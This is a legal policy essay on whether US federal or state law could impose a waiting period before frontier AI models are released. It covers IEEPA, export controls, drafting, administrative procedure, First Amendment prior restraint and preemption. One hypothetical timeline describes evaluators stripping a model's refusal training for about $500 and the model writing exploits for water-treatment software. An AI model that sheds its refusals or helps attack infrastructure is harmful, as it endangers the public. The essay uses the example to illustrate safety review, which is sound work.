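Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He may then prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, or block them "during the pendency of an investigation". This second power looks more like a waiting period than anything in the Defense Production Act, because it lets officials hold up a transaction while they study it.

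The president could probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to delay some dealings between an American company and a Chinese model developer, or a sale of model weights to a foreign buyer. He would have much more trouble using it to stop an American company from offering its own model to American users. The government might argue that foreigners own shares in the company or will also use the model, but by that reasoning IEEPA would cover most large American businesses. IEEPA is also meant for unusual threats, so a standing 30-day wait for every new model would fit it poorly.

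IEEPA exempts informational materials such as books, films and news. In 2020, federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Fable and its outputs arguably qualify too, though no court has decided this. The Treasury Department reads the exemption as covering material that already exists. A file of weights fits that description better than a chatbot's answer, which doesn't exist until someone asks for it. The exemption could therefore be strongest for open-weight models, where a delay would be most useful.

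### Export controls

The Commerce Department probably used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 against Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) called this "a significant new application" of export control powers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license for any export, reexport or "transfer (in-country)", which means a change of user or use within a foreign country. The order did not forbid Anthropic to serve American citizens or permanent residents in the United States, so a developer with reliable identity checks could have kept serving them.

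Even the restriction on foreigners was legally doubtful. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the order cited a rule on military-intelligence uses that covers users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreign nationals. The order also depended on treating access to a model as a "release" of technology, although Fable's users typed prompts and read answers without seeing its weights or source code. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

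Commerce could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by distillation. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the rules already allow a similar risk with ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program does not count as an export, although a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks export control law could plausibly support some narrower controls. Weights are the clearest case, but they normally stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Some outputs, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, might also count as controlled technology. That would support restricting those outputs, but it would support restricting the whole model only if its filters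 did not work. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online.

The rules also exempt published software. A developer that posted a model's weights for anyone to download could claim this exemption, although it is less clear whether the exemption would apply if a government letter arrived before the posting. Export controls set no time limit after which a company may proceed without a license, so if officials do not reply, the company has to keep waiting.

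A lawsuit might have clarified some of this. Legion LegalTech, which used Anthropic's models, sued on June 23. It asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction against its enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the court never ruled on the government's theory.

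| Law | What it could stop | Who is affected | Why it gives no general waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Civilian supply of scarce goods, and perhaps services | American suppliers and their customers | Its purpose is to secure supplies for defense |
| IEEPA | Dealings in property with a foreign interest | Foreigners and Americans who deal with them | It needs an emergency and a foreign link, and exempts informational materials |
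| Export Control Reform Act | Exports, and the release of controlled technology to foreigners | Exporters and foreign users | It does not cover American users at home, and silence means no |

These laws can support an emergency order against a particular foreign danger, but Mark and Scher conclude that the authority to approve or restrict releases in general "simply does not currently exist". The 2026 rulings have made it harder to argue that it does.

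### What a new statute would have to settle

An act of Congress could solve the problem of authority in a sentence, by forbidding release until a stated period after notice has ended. Mark and Scher think the act would not have to spell out every restriction, as long as they clearly fell within the agency's power. But vague wording would leave judges to settle the details one lawsuit at a time. A careful drafter would cover at least these points:

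1. **Covered models.** Congress should set a threshold itself or expressly let the agency set one within limits, because a court would otherwise decide what "frontier model" means. The act should also define release, so that it clearly includes publishing weights, selling online access and launching a major new version.
2. **A complete notice.** The act should list what the notice must contain, because the clock depends on it.
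3. **Extensions.** It should say who may extend the period, for what reason and how often. An agency that had to rely on an implied power to stop the clock would probably lose in court.
4. **The standard and burden of proof.** The regulator might have to show that a release would probably give attackers substantial new help in causing a catastrophe, and that the developer's safeguards are inadequate.
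5. **Silence.** The act should state that a developer may release its model if the regulator has not objected by the deadline.

A developer could enforce a narrow standard in court. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 car-safety ruling in *State Farm*, an agency acts unlawfully if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. If the act mentioned only catastrophic harm, a developer could challenge an objection that was really about its model's political answers. The developer would still need evidence of that motive.

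A regulator's silence has caused trouble in electricity regulation. Under the Federal Power Act, an electric utility normally gives 60 days' notice of a new rate, which takes effect unless the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission suspends it. In 2014 the commissioners split two to two over the results of a New England power auction, and the rates took effect without a decision. A consumer group sued, but an appeals court ruled in 2016 that the commission had taken no action for judges to review. In 2018 Congress changed the law to let opponents sue after such a deadlock.

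An AI law would also need to settle whether outsiders can sue when the regulator stays silent. A cautious developer might not trust the deadline if they could, but without such suits nobody could make an understaffed regulator explain why it had let a dangerous model through. Letting outsiders sue over the regulator's general performance, but not over each release, might be a reasonable compromise.

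### What administrative law adds

The regulator would then have to write detailed rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, an agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and explains its final version. Significant rules also go to a White House office for review. The process often takes more than a year, and Mark and Scher worry that a test written at the start could be out of date by the time the rules are final.

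The APA lets agencies skip the comment period for rules about military or foreign affairs, and in an emergency. Mark and Scher think AI rules could qualify, but this seems optimistic for a permanent rule about domestic releases. Congress could save more time by putting the main numbers in the act and letting the agency issue temporary rules at once and take comments afterwards.

#### Reasons and a hearing

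An objection to one model is an order, so it needs no public comment period. The APA requires little more than brief reasons, unless another statute requires a hearing. But a court can cancel an order that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". Judges normally look only at the evidence the agency had when it decided, so by the time it objects, the regulator needs a file containing the test results, the developer's reply and its own reasoning.

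The June export order involved far less procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the APA's rules on public comment and court review. A new act could copy that exemption to save time, but doing so would remove much of the protection against favoritism.

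The Constitution's guarantee of due process may also require giving developers a chance to be heard. Mark and Scher rate this risk as negligible but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If the act allows release on day 31 unless the regulator makes certain findings, a developer has a strong claim to answer those findings first.

In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, should have seen the unclassified evidence against it and had a chance to rebut it before President Barack Obama ordered the company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. An AI regulator could similarly keep classified tests secret but would have to share its unclassified evidence with the developer.

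#### A court that rules in time

Rozenshtein notes that judges can sometimes issue a temporary restraining order, which freezes a government action, within days. Other cases are much slower. President Trump announced the first emergency tariffs in February 2025, and the lower courts that ruled against them put their own rulings on hold. According to the Congressional Research Service, the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court's decision a year later. If a challenge to a waiting period took that long, few AI companies would care about winning the right to release a year-old model.

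Sending cases straight to an appeals court would not guarantee a quick ruling. Congress did this for challenges to its 2024 law on TikTok, and the appeals court still took seven months to rule. It is also awkward for Congress to order judges to decide by a certain day. It would be better to let the government's objection expire unless a judge extends it. The government would then have the strongest reason to hurry, although a dangerous model might be released if the judge is slow.

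#### Secrets and money

A notice could contain some of a company's most valuable information, such as test results, or even give access to its model's weights. It is already a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authority, and the Supreme Court has held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep. A new act should also exempt notices from public-records requests, as merger law does. It could draw further protections from Executive Order 14409, including cybersecurity and safeguards against dishonest insiders. The act would need to allow disclosure in court cases, with secret material under seal.

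The regulator would also need money from Congress, because an agency may spend only what Congress provides. A new regulator could be short of staff in its first year, because a stopgap law usually keeps programs at their old funding levels. The current stopgap law expires on December 11, according to GovConWire. A government shutdown would be worse, because a 30-day review period could begin and end while most reviewers were furloughed. The shutdown in the fall of 2025 lasted 43 days. Congress would have to either pause the review period during a shutdown or let essential reviewers keep working.

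### An objection on day 25

Suppose Congress passes such an act with a 30-day window. A government objection delays a model's release for another 14 days. If the government asks a federal judge for an injunction within those 14 days, the delay continues for up to 21 days from the request, then ends unless the judge has granted the injunction. A hypothetical company, Alder, plans to publish a new model's weights on April 1, 2027.

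- **March 1 (day 0):** The regulator confirms that Alder's notice is complete.
- **March 15 (day 14):** Testers send Alder their first findings. The model built working attacks on nine out of 20 flaws in software that runs water-treatment plants. For about $500 of extra training, the testers also removed its habit of refusing dangerous requests.
- **March 22 (day 21):** Alder replies that an open-weight rival can already attack six of the flaws, and that most plants have repaired them.
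- **March 26 (day 25):** The regulator objects. Its order explains the danger, answers Alder's reply and says it would accept a release on Alder's own servers. A classified appendix goes only to lawyers with security clearances.
- **March 31 (day 30):** The window would have closed, but the objection keeps the weights private.
- **April 7:** The government asks a federal judge for an injunction, two days before the 14-day hold runs out.
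- **April 19:** The judge hears both sides, partly behind closed doors.
- **April 26:** The judge rules, two days before the hold would have ended.

The judge would first check that the act covers the model, without deferring to the regulator. This would be quick if Alder used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the act's threshold is 10^26. The two sides would mainly argue about the rival model. If the regulator had tested it and found that it could attack only two of the flaws, the government would probably win. Alder could still sell access from its own servers, because the regulator objected only to publishing the weights. If nobody had tested the rival, the regulator would have missed an important part of the problem, and Alder would probably win.

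If Alder won, the ruling would come 25 days after its planned release. The government would want to appeal, but Alder could publish the weights within minutes of the ruling, and no appeals court could then retrieve them. The act would therefore need a short automatic pause after such a ruling, perhaps three days, so that the government could ask an appeals court to keep the hold in place. The pause would be unnecessary for a model on Alder's own servers, because a court could still order Alder to switch it off.

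## Would a compulsory wait violate the First Amendment?

Alder, the hypothetical company that wanted to publish its model's weights, could also argue that the waiting period was unconstitutional. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts are especially hostile to laws that make people get official permission before they speak. A short objection window with a quick court hearing would probably survive a challenge, but an open-ended or secret review might well not. Both predictions are tentative because the Supreme Court has never decided whether a language model or its answers count as speech.

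### The rule against prior restraint

A prior restraint is a law or order that stops people from publishing something until an official or a judge allows it. Punishment after publication, such as damages for libel, lets the public see the material first. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), Justice Antonin Scalia traced the rule against prior restraints to England's Printing Act of 1662, which required printers to submit every work to an official with broad power to suppress it.

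The rule has exceptions, but they are narrow. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority wrote that the government had to show publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, a federal judge ordered a magazine, The Progressive, not to publish an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. As Mark and Scher recount, the government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

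If releasing a model is a form of speech, a waiting period is a prior restraint, because a developer that published a harmless model on day ten of a 30-day wait would be breaking the law.

### Two cases about encryption code

Judges faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the government required a license to export encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with him. They held that cryptographers use source code, the text of a program as people write and read it, much as mathematicians use equations, and that it did not lose its protection because it could also run a computer. The dissenting judge thought that most people wanted encryption code to encrypt data, so exporting it was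 closer to conduct than to speech.

The majority objected to three features of the license rules. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a standard the judges considered almost no limit. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but no deadline applied after a referral. An applicant who was refused a license could not go to court.

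Lawyers still cite this opinion, but no court has to follow it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the Ninth Circuit withdrew it later in 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a trial judge ended the case because Bernstein lacked standing, the concrete injury a person needs in order to sue.

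Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that holding still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But the court added that judges should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the license rule was valid.

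The Junger judges indicated that intermediate scrutiny would apply, under which the government needs an important interest and must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that single out speech because of its content. Under that test, the government needs a compelling interest and a rule that restricts little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher list several later cases in which courts upheld limits on software, including programs that defeat copy protection, because of what the software did.

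### Which parts of a model are speech?

Source code has the best claim to protection, because engineers write it for one another as well as for machines. A waiting period could avoid most of this dispute by applying only to the weights and access to the finished model, not to code or research papers.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, which are numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads one by one. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, but overstate the Bernstein opinion when they say the judges declined to protect object code. The judges expressed no view on it because Snuffle did not involve any. A developer could argue that researchers study published weights to learn how models work, as cryptographers study code. The argument has some force, but most people who download weights want to use the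 model.

A model's answers look much more like speech, although it is unclear whose speech they are. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will give a model rights of its own, but they think courts will probably protect its text as its users' speech. Readers have rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, without asking whether the foreign authors had First Amendment rights.

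The best-known ruling on chatbot answers left open whether those answers are speech. A mother sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had been using one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, notes that she tied this refusal to the early stage of the case and allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court ruled.

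Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts that ruling with one from a Georgia state court, which suggested that a chatbot's answers could be expressive speech. More rulings may follow. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense against a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband.

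Paid access to a hosted model is a service, but cutting it off also cuts off the model's answers. The Supreme Court's January 2025 ruling on TikTok may be the closest guide. The law in that case required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, and the justices assumed, without deciding, that this restricted speech. They upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data, regardless of the videos' content. The government could ask for the same standard if it delayed a model because of its hacking ability. But AI testers would have to examine what a model produces, while officials could apply the TikTok law without watching any videos.

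### The Freedman safeguards

Even when a law covers protected speech, officials may sometimes review material before publication if the law limits their power tightly enough. The leading case began when a Baltimore theater owner named Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the film would have passed, but convicted him anyway. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the justices reversed the conviction and set out three safeguards:

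1. **Short, fixed time.** Within a brief period stated in the law, officials must either allow the film or go to court. Any hold before the court rules must also be as short as possible.
2. **Burden on the government.** Officials must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film.
3. **Prompt court review.** The exhibitor must get a quick final decision from a judge.

Maryland's law had none of these. It set no deadline for the censors, and in the only reported case that gives dates, the exhibitor waited six months for a final victory in court.

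Courts do not always impose all the Freedman requirements. In the Chicago case, the justices did not apply them to permits for large events in parks, because officials considered matters such as safety and competing bookings, not what speakers would say. Mark and Scher suggest that a content-neutral AI rule might also escape the requirements, but Congress would be unwise to count on that. Chicago was allocating limited public space, and a developer's own website is not public space. A judge might also decide that testing a model's answers means judging their content.

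### Drafting a window that meets them

The imaginary act in Alder's case already has most of the safeguards. Its longest wait without a judge's approval is 65 days: 30 for the review, 14 for the government to go to court and 21 for the judge to rule. In a 1971 case about obscene photographs that customs officers had seized, the Supreme Court gave the government 14 days to start a court case and the trial court 60 days to finish it. Alder's judge has to rule faster than the 1971 limit requires, but the government gets up to 44 days, rather than 14, before it must go to court.

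The government would reply that testing a model takes longer than watching a film. It could also point out that the Court in Freedman declined to set rigid time limits and suggested letting exhibitors submit films well before opening night. An AI law could similarly let developers give notice as soon as they have a nearly final model. If Alder gave notice 65 days before its planned release, even a disputed review would not delay the release unless the government won. Congress could also cut two weeks from the process by requiring the government to go to court on the day it objects.

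| Safeguard | What the act could provide |
|---|---|
| Short, fixed time | The developer may release on day 30 unless the government has objected and gone to court |
| Limited hold | The hold ends 21 days after the government goes to court unless a judge extends it |
| Burden on the government | The government must prove that release would give attackers substantial new help in causing a catastrophe |
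| Prompt final decision | Any injunction ends after 60 days unless the court has finished the full trial |
| Narrow standard | The regulator may consider only listed abilities, and never a model's opinions |

The fourth row fills a gap in the earlier example, where Alder's judge ruled only on a preliminary injunction. Without an automatic end date, that injunction could last for years while the lawyers prepared for trial. But if it expired before a slow court had ruled, a dangerous open-weight model could be released, so Congress might allow one short extension.

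The justices in Freedman also wanted both sides to argue before a judge. Classified evidence makes this harder, though Alder's lawyers with security clearances could at least challenge that evidence.

### Why indefinite and secret reviews are more exposed

A licensing rule with no deadline has the main fault of Maryland's film law, because an official can suppress speech by doing nothing. The government issued the June 2026 export order against Anthropic under the same body of rules that Bernstein had challenged. The order set no date by which the company could resume service, and Congress has exempted most such orders from ordinary court review. The government might argue that the order restricted only foreigners, but the Bernstein judges rejected a version of that argument because they were concerned with the speaker's right to reach an audience, including a foreign one.

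If officials do not publish their standard, a judge cannot easily tell whether they delayed a model because of its hacking ability or because they disliked its maker. The Center for American Progress says current federal reviews take place in "near-total secrecy". Developers may also censor themselves. In Bernstein's case, the judges cited evidence that software companies avoided criticizing the export officials they depended on for licenses.

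A review that officials call voluntary may still violate the First Amendment. In 1963 the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island scheme in which a state commission sent warnings to book distributors, even though the commission could not ban books. In 2024 the Court unanimously held that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech. OpenAI could have tried to use these cases when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6, but it would have had to show that the officials threatened it. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already described White House control over access to Anthropic's Mythos as a prior restraint, though he thought a well-run version could be the right policy.

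### Would a well-drafted wait survive?

Good procedure alone would not make the law constitutional. The Freedman rules let officials block only films that the First Amendment does not protect, such as obscene ones, and courts have not recognized a similar exception for dangerous AI models. If a court held that a model is protected speech, the government would also have to justify the delay under intermediate or strict scrutiny.

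Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules could probably be upheld as an "administrative prior restraint", meaning a licensing system with clear standards and safeguards. They expect some safety tests to be content-neutral and to pass intermediate scrutiny. Rules against instructions for biological weapons would probably target content and face strict scrutiny. For those rules they rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups without requiring the government to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. In a later version of their paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, they say more cautiously that First Amendment protection "does not foreclose regulation".

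Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project offers less support for restricting open-weight models than some suggest. The Court stressed that the ban on material support for terrorist groups covered only help coordinated with listed foreign groups and left independent speech alone. A developer that publishes weights for everyone is not coordinating with a terrorist group, even if terrorists later download them.

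The best argument against a wait starts from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which most of the justices said that the First Amendment protects social media companies when they choose which posts to display, as it protects newspaper editors when they choose articles. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) extends this reasoning to developers, who decide how their models should answer, and adds that users have a right to receive the answers. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, likewise argues for strict scrutiny, the harder test. On this view, a waiting period stops a publisher from reaching willing readers before anyone has shown that the material would harm them. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that if the First Amendment does not protect a model's output, the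 government will have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people.

That argument would be very strong against a regulator that objected to a model's views on elections. It is weaker if the regulator objects to a model breaking into a computer during a test, because the First Amendment does not protect break-ins. The comparison with editors is also uncertain. In Moody, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has "made an inherently expressive choice" when a platform leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful (quoted in *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*). At a September 2026 panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do is expressive, but rejected the idea that everything about AI is speech.

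Mark and Scher are probably right about a short window limited to a few catastrophic abilities. The government would have its strongest case if it objected to a model's ability to carry out attacks and still let the developer offer the model in a safer form, as the regulator did with Alder. Its case would be weaker if it objected to written answers about pathogens, and weakest under a licensing rule that let officials delay any model for as long as they liked.

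### Reports raise a separate question

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. This matters for the notices and transparency reports that developers must write, whether or not they have to wait. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products but are more skeptical when a company must give an opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

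Sokhansanj and Arnold warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that state disclosure rules for AI companies may also violate the First Amendment, and they call California an early test case. A developer could argue that a public assessment of catastrophic risk is a disputed opinion, even if the model's release date is a plain fact. A confidential notice to a regulator would probably be easier to defend, since the developer would not have to tell the public anything. Congress should therefore tie the waiting period to the confidential notice, so that the wait would still apply if a court struck down the duty to publish a report.

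## Could a US state impose a waiting period on its own?

The First Amendment binds the states as well as Congress, so a state waiting period would need the same short deadlines and quick court hearings as a federal one. Courts can also strike down a state law, but not a federal one, for burdening interstate trade too heavily, and Congress can override a state law with its own. A short wait that affected only one state would probably survive in court today, but several proposals in Congress would override it.

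### Limits on state laws that burden trade

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long held that the clause also restricts the states when Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

The clearest violation is discrimination. A state may not favor its own businesses over out-of-state competitors unless it has no other way to serve a legitimate purpose. In 2005 the Court struck down Michigan and New York rules that made it easier for local wineries than for out-of-state ones to ship directly to customers.

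A law that treats everyone alike can still fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which invalidates a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at a plant 31 miles away in California, which would have required a new packing shed costing about $200,000. The state mainly wanted Arizona to get the credit for good melons. The Court ruled against Arizona.

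Challengers also used to argue that a state law was invalid if, in practice, it controlled business in other states. Pork producers tried this argument and the Pike test in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The producers estimated that the law would increase farm costs by 9.2% and said they could not practically raise separate pigs for one state.

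All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with effects elsewhere. Five also rejected the Pike claim, for different reasons. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Clarence Thomas thought that judges cannot weigh animal welfare against money and that the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Justice Barrett accepted only the first reason, and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan only the second. Barrett and the four dissenters thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden, so the Pike test still applies, though it is weaker than it was.

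The ruling also left in place a narrower limit that bars a state from directly regulating deals that take place wholly outside it. In 2025 a federal appeals court relied on this limit to block a Minnesota law on drug prices because the law applied to sales between companies in other states.

### Two state waiting periods for takeovers

The Supreme Court has struck down one state waiting period. Illinois required anyone making a tender offer for a company with certain links to the state to file a notice 20 days before the offer took effect. A state official could hold hearings and block an offer he considered unfair. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), five justices held that the law failed the Pike test. The law let Illinois hold up an offer to shareholders across the country, and the Court saw no legitimate reason for Illinois to protect shareholders who lived elsewhere.

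Five years later the Court upheld an Indiana law that could delay a takeover by up to 50 days. The Court allowed this longer delay because the law applied only to companies incorporated in Indiana, and the state had a better claim to regulate companies whose internal rules it had always set.

### Thirty days' notice in New York

Suppose New York passed a law forbidding developers to offer a new frontier model to people in New York until 30 days after notifying the state. Unless the legislature exempted local start-ups, the law would not discriminate, since it would apply equally to developers from New York, California and France.

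The bigger problem is that the law might delay a model's release everywhere. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot keep them out of one state. A hosted model is easier to restrict, because a company can estimate where its users are. Sports-betting apps already check which state a customer is in, and GovAI's study found that developers had temporarily kept many models out of Europe. But some New Yorkers would disguise their location, and an Ohio software firm that had built the model into its product might have customers in New York. A cautious developer might wait 30 days before releasing the model to anyone, much as Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone in June because it could not check users' nationality.

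New York has about 6% of the country's population, and its existing law treats a developer as large at $500 million in annual revenue. If a developer of that size earned all its revenue from American sales of the new model, losing 30 days of sales would cost it about $41 million nationwide, but only about $2.4 million if it could hold back the model in New York alone. The real figures would be lower, because customers would keep paying for older models.

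A developer's lawyers would begin with the Illinois case and point out that the other 94% of Americans had no vote on New York's law. They would then dispute the law's benefits. Blocking access only in New York would do little for a hospital in Albany, because a hacker in Ohio could still use the new model to attack it. A nationwide delay would give the hospital a real head start, but only by stopping sales in the other 49 states.

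The state would rely on *Ross*, which allowed California to set conditions for its own market even though farmers elsewhere had to change how they raised pigs. A month's wait is a smaller demand than rebuilding barns. New York could also argue that if judges cannot weigh animal welfare against money, they cannot weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a month's sales either. And a developer that chose to delay everywhere for convenience would be partly responsible for the cost.

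The state has the better argument for hosted models, especially if its law accepts reasonable location checks. A law that forbade release anywhere until New York's 30 days had passed would look much more like the Illinois law and would probably fail. A wait would be most useful for open weights, but they are also the most awkward case, because a developer can obey even the narrower law only by withholding them from everyone.

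California might be in a stronger position than New York because several frontier developers are headquartered there. In June 2026 a federal judge let job applicants in other states pursue claims under California's employment law against Workday, which makes software for screening applicants. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that she relied on the fact that Workday designs and runs the software from California. The ruling was about the reach of one statute, not the Commerce Clause, but a court might similarly accept that California can regulate release decisions made in San Francisco. A developer could respond by moving the people who make those decisions out of the state.

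### Why a published report is easier to defend

A publication duty raises far fewer of these problems. A developer can post one report on its website, with small additions to satisfy several states, and sell the model in all of them on the same day. The burden on interstate trade is mostly the cost of writing the report.

With state waiting periods, a developer that couldn't treat each state as a separate market would have to follow the slowest one. If three states required 30, 45 and 60 days and the developer notified them all on the same day, the whole country would wait 60 days. If the 60-day state's clock started only when the other two had finished, the country would wait 45 + 60 = 105 days. Morrison Foerster quotes President Trump's complaint that under a patchwork of state AI laws "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules", which would be close to literally true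 of waiting periods.

### When federal law overrides state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and it takes three main forms:

- **Express preemption:** Congress states in a law which state rules it is displacing.
- **Field preemption:** Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona penalty for immigrants who failed to carry registration papers on this ground, because federal law already covered registration.
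- **Conflict preemption:** a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law gets in the way of what Congress wanted. In 2000 the Court blocked a lawsuit that would in effect have made airbags compulsory under state law, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices.

None of these seems to rule out a state waiting period at present. No federal statute sets general rules for releasing AI models, so there is no express ban on state rules and very little federal regulation that could displace them. A developer could also obey both state and federal law by waiting. The airbag case would matter more if Congress passed a law that deliberately left the release date to developers.

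An executive order alone cannot override state law, because the Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties superior to state law but does not do the same for presidential orders. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners on death row. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that his memorandum did not bind Texas, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him that power. For the same reason, the clause in Executive Order 14409 that rules out mandatory federal licensing does not stop a state from creating its own requirement.

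### The December 2025 order

Trump's order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore targets state AI laws indirectly. Morrison Foerster describes its main methods. The Attorney General had to create a task force to sue states on the grounds that their laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal rules or are otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list state laws that conflict with the administration's policy, and had to withhold broadband grants from states with "onerous" ones. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

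The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The commission would need statutory authority to do this, and its chairman had suggested relying on a law that bars states from blocking telecommunications services. That law seems a poor basis for overriding a waiting period, because delaying a chatbot's release by a month does not stop anyone from providing a phone or internet connection.

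Threatening to withhold money is legally doubtful too. Morrison Foerster explains that conditions on federal grants must relate to the grant's purpose and must not be coercive. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, since drunk driving makes highways dangerous. In 2012 it refused to let Congress put all of a state's Medicaid money at risk. Rural broadband is much less closely related to the release date of an AI model than drinking is to road safety. The administration would also have to show that Congress had authorized the condition, and appeals courts split over a similar attempt to withhold money from "sanctuary cities" during Trump's first term.

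The best-known lawsuits over AI laws so far have not been about delaying a model's release, so they offer little guidance on how a court would treat a state waiting period. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. In April xAI sued Colorado over its law on discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined that case on xAI's side and argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado has since replaced the law with a less onerous one (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

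### The three-year bar in the June draft

Congress, unlike the president, can override state AI laws, and it has considered several ways to do so. The original version of 2025's One Big Beautiful Bill Act included a ten-year ban on state AI rules (Hung, 2026). The ban would have blocked a state waiting period until about 2035 without putting any federal safety rules in its place. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to one.

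Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) offered more of a trade on June 4, 2026. Their draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act combined federal safety duties with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would "federalize".

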